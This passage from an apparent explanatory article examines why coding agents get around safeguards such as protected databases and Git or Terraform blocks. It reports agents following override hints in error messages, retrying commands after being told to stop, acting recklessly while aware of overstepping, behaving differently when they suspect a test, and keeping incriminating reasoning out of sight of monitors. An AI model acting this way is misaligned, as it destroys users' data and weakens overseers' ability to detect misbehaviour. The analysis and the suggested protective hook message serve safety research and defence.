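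An agent may also treat a block as a fault to repair. Much of a coding agent's work is fixing errors, and "access denied" can look much like a missing package or a wrong file path. Sometimes the block is a fault, as when a malfunctioning check blocked Fable 5.1's version-control commands. But this explanation cannot cover every case, because Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that the model is aware of overstepping while it takes reckless actions. None of the tests above changed only whether a refusal looked like a rule or a malfunction, so they don't show how much this explains agents' behavior.

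Error messages that name the override may make agents more likely to bypass a safeguard. When `prevent_destroy` blocks a plan, Terraform's error message suggests turning the setting off. When Git refuses to delete an unmerged branch, its message includes the command that forces the deletion. These suggestions help a person who knows the data is expendable, but an agent that has learned to follow error messages, which is usually the right thing to do, could take them as the next step.

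This explanation is also untested, but a simple experiment could test it. A researcher could give agents the same protected test database, with and without the override named in the error message, and compare how often they remove the protection. The Auto-review results suggest that better wording would only partly solve the problem, since Sol sometimes retried a command just after a message had told it not to.

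In the meantime, a team can improve the messages it controls. The justification in a Codex rule or the output of a Claude Code hook could read:

```
This database is protected on purpose.
Do not remove the protection or delete the data another way.
Report this message to the user and wait.
```

Terraform and Git have built-in error messages, so for those tools the team can add a general rule to the project instructions that agents should not treat a suggestion in an error message as permission to follow it.

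### From simulated tasks to ordinary use

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates aren't directly comparable. Every run in OpenAI's Auto-review test starts with a denial, while Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% covers all monitored completions, many of which probably never meet a block. If one completion in 1,000 met a block, a rate of 0.01% of all completions would mean that the model tried to get around one block in ten. Anthropic's cards don't give the number of blocks, so readers can't calculate the rate per block.

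Simulations can also differ from real work in ways that change the result. In OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks, each model produced only the final turn of a conversation, and another model supplied the tools' responses. A judge comparing Astra's simulated runs with the real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulation is fairly realistic. But the method would not detect an agent that becomes more careless over many turns, and the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ from that of other users.

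A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, either more carefully because it expects to be graded or more recklessly because it thinks nothing in the environment is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercises were simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence in either direction.

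Some of the fall in severity-3 flags could also come from misaligned behaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor judges misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. This matters less for data loss than for subtler problems, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually detect highly destructive actions from the actions alone.
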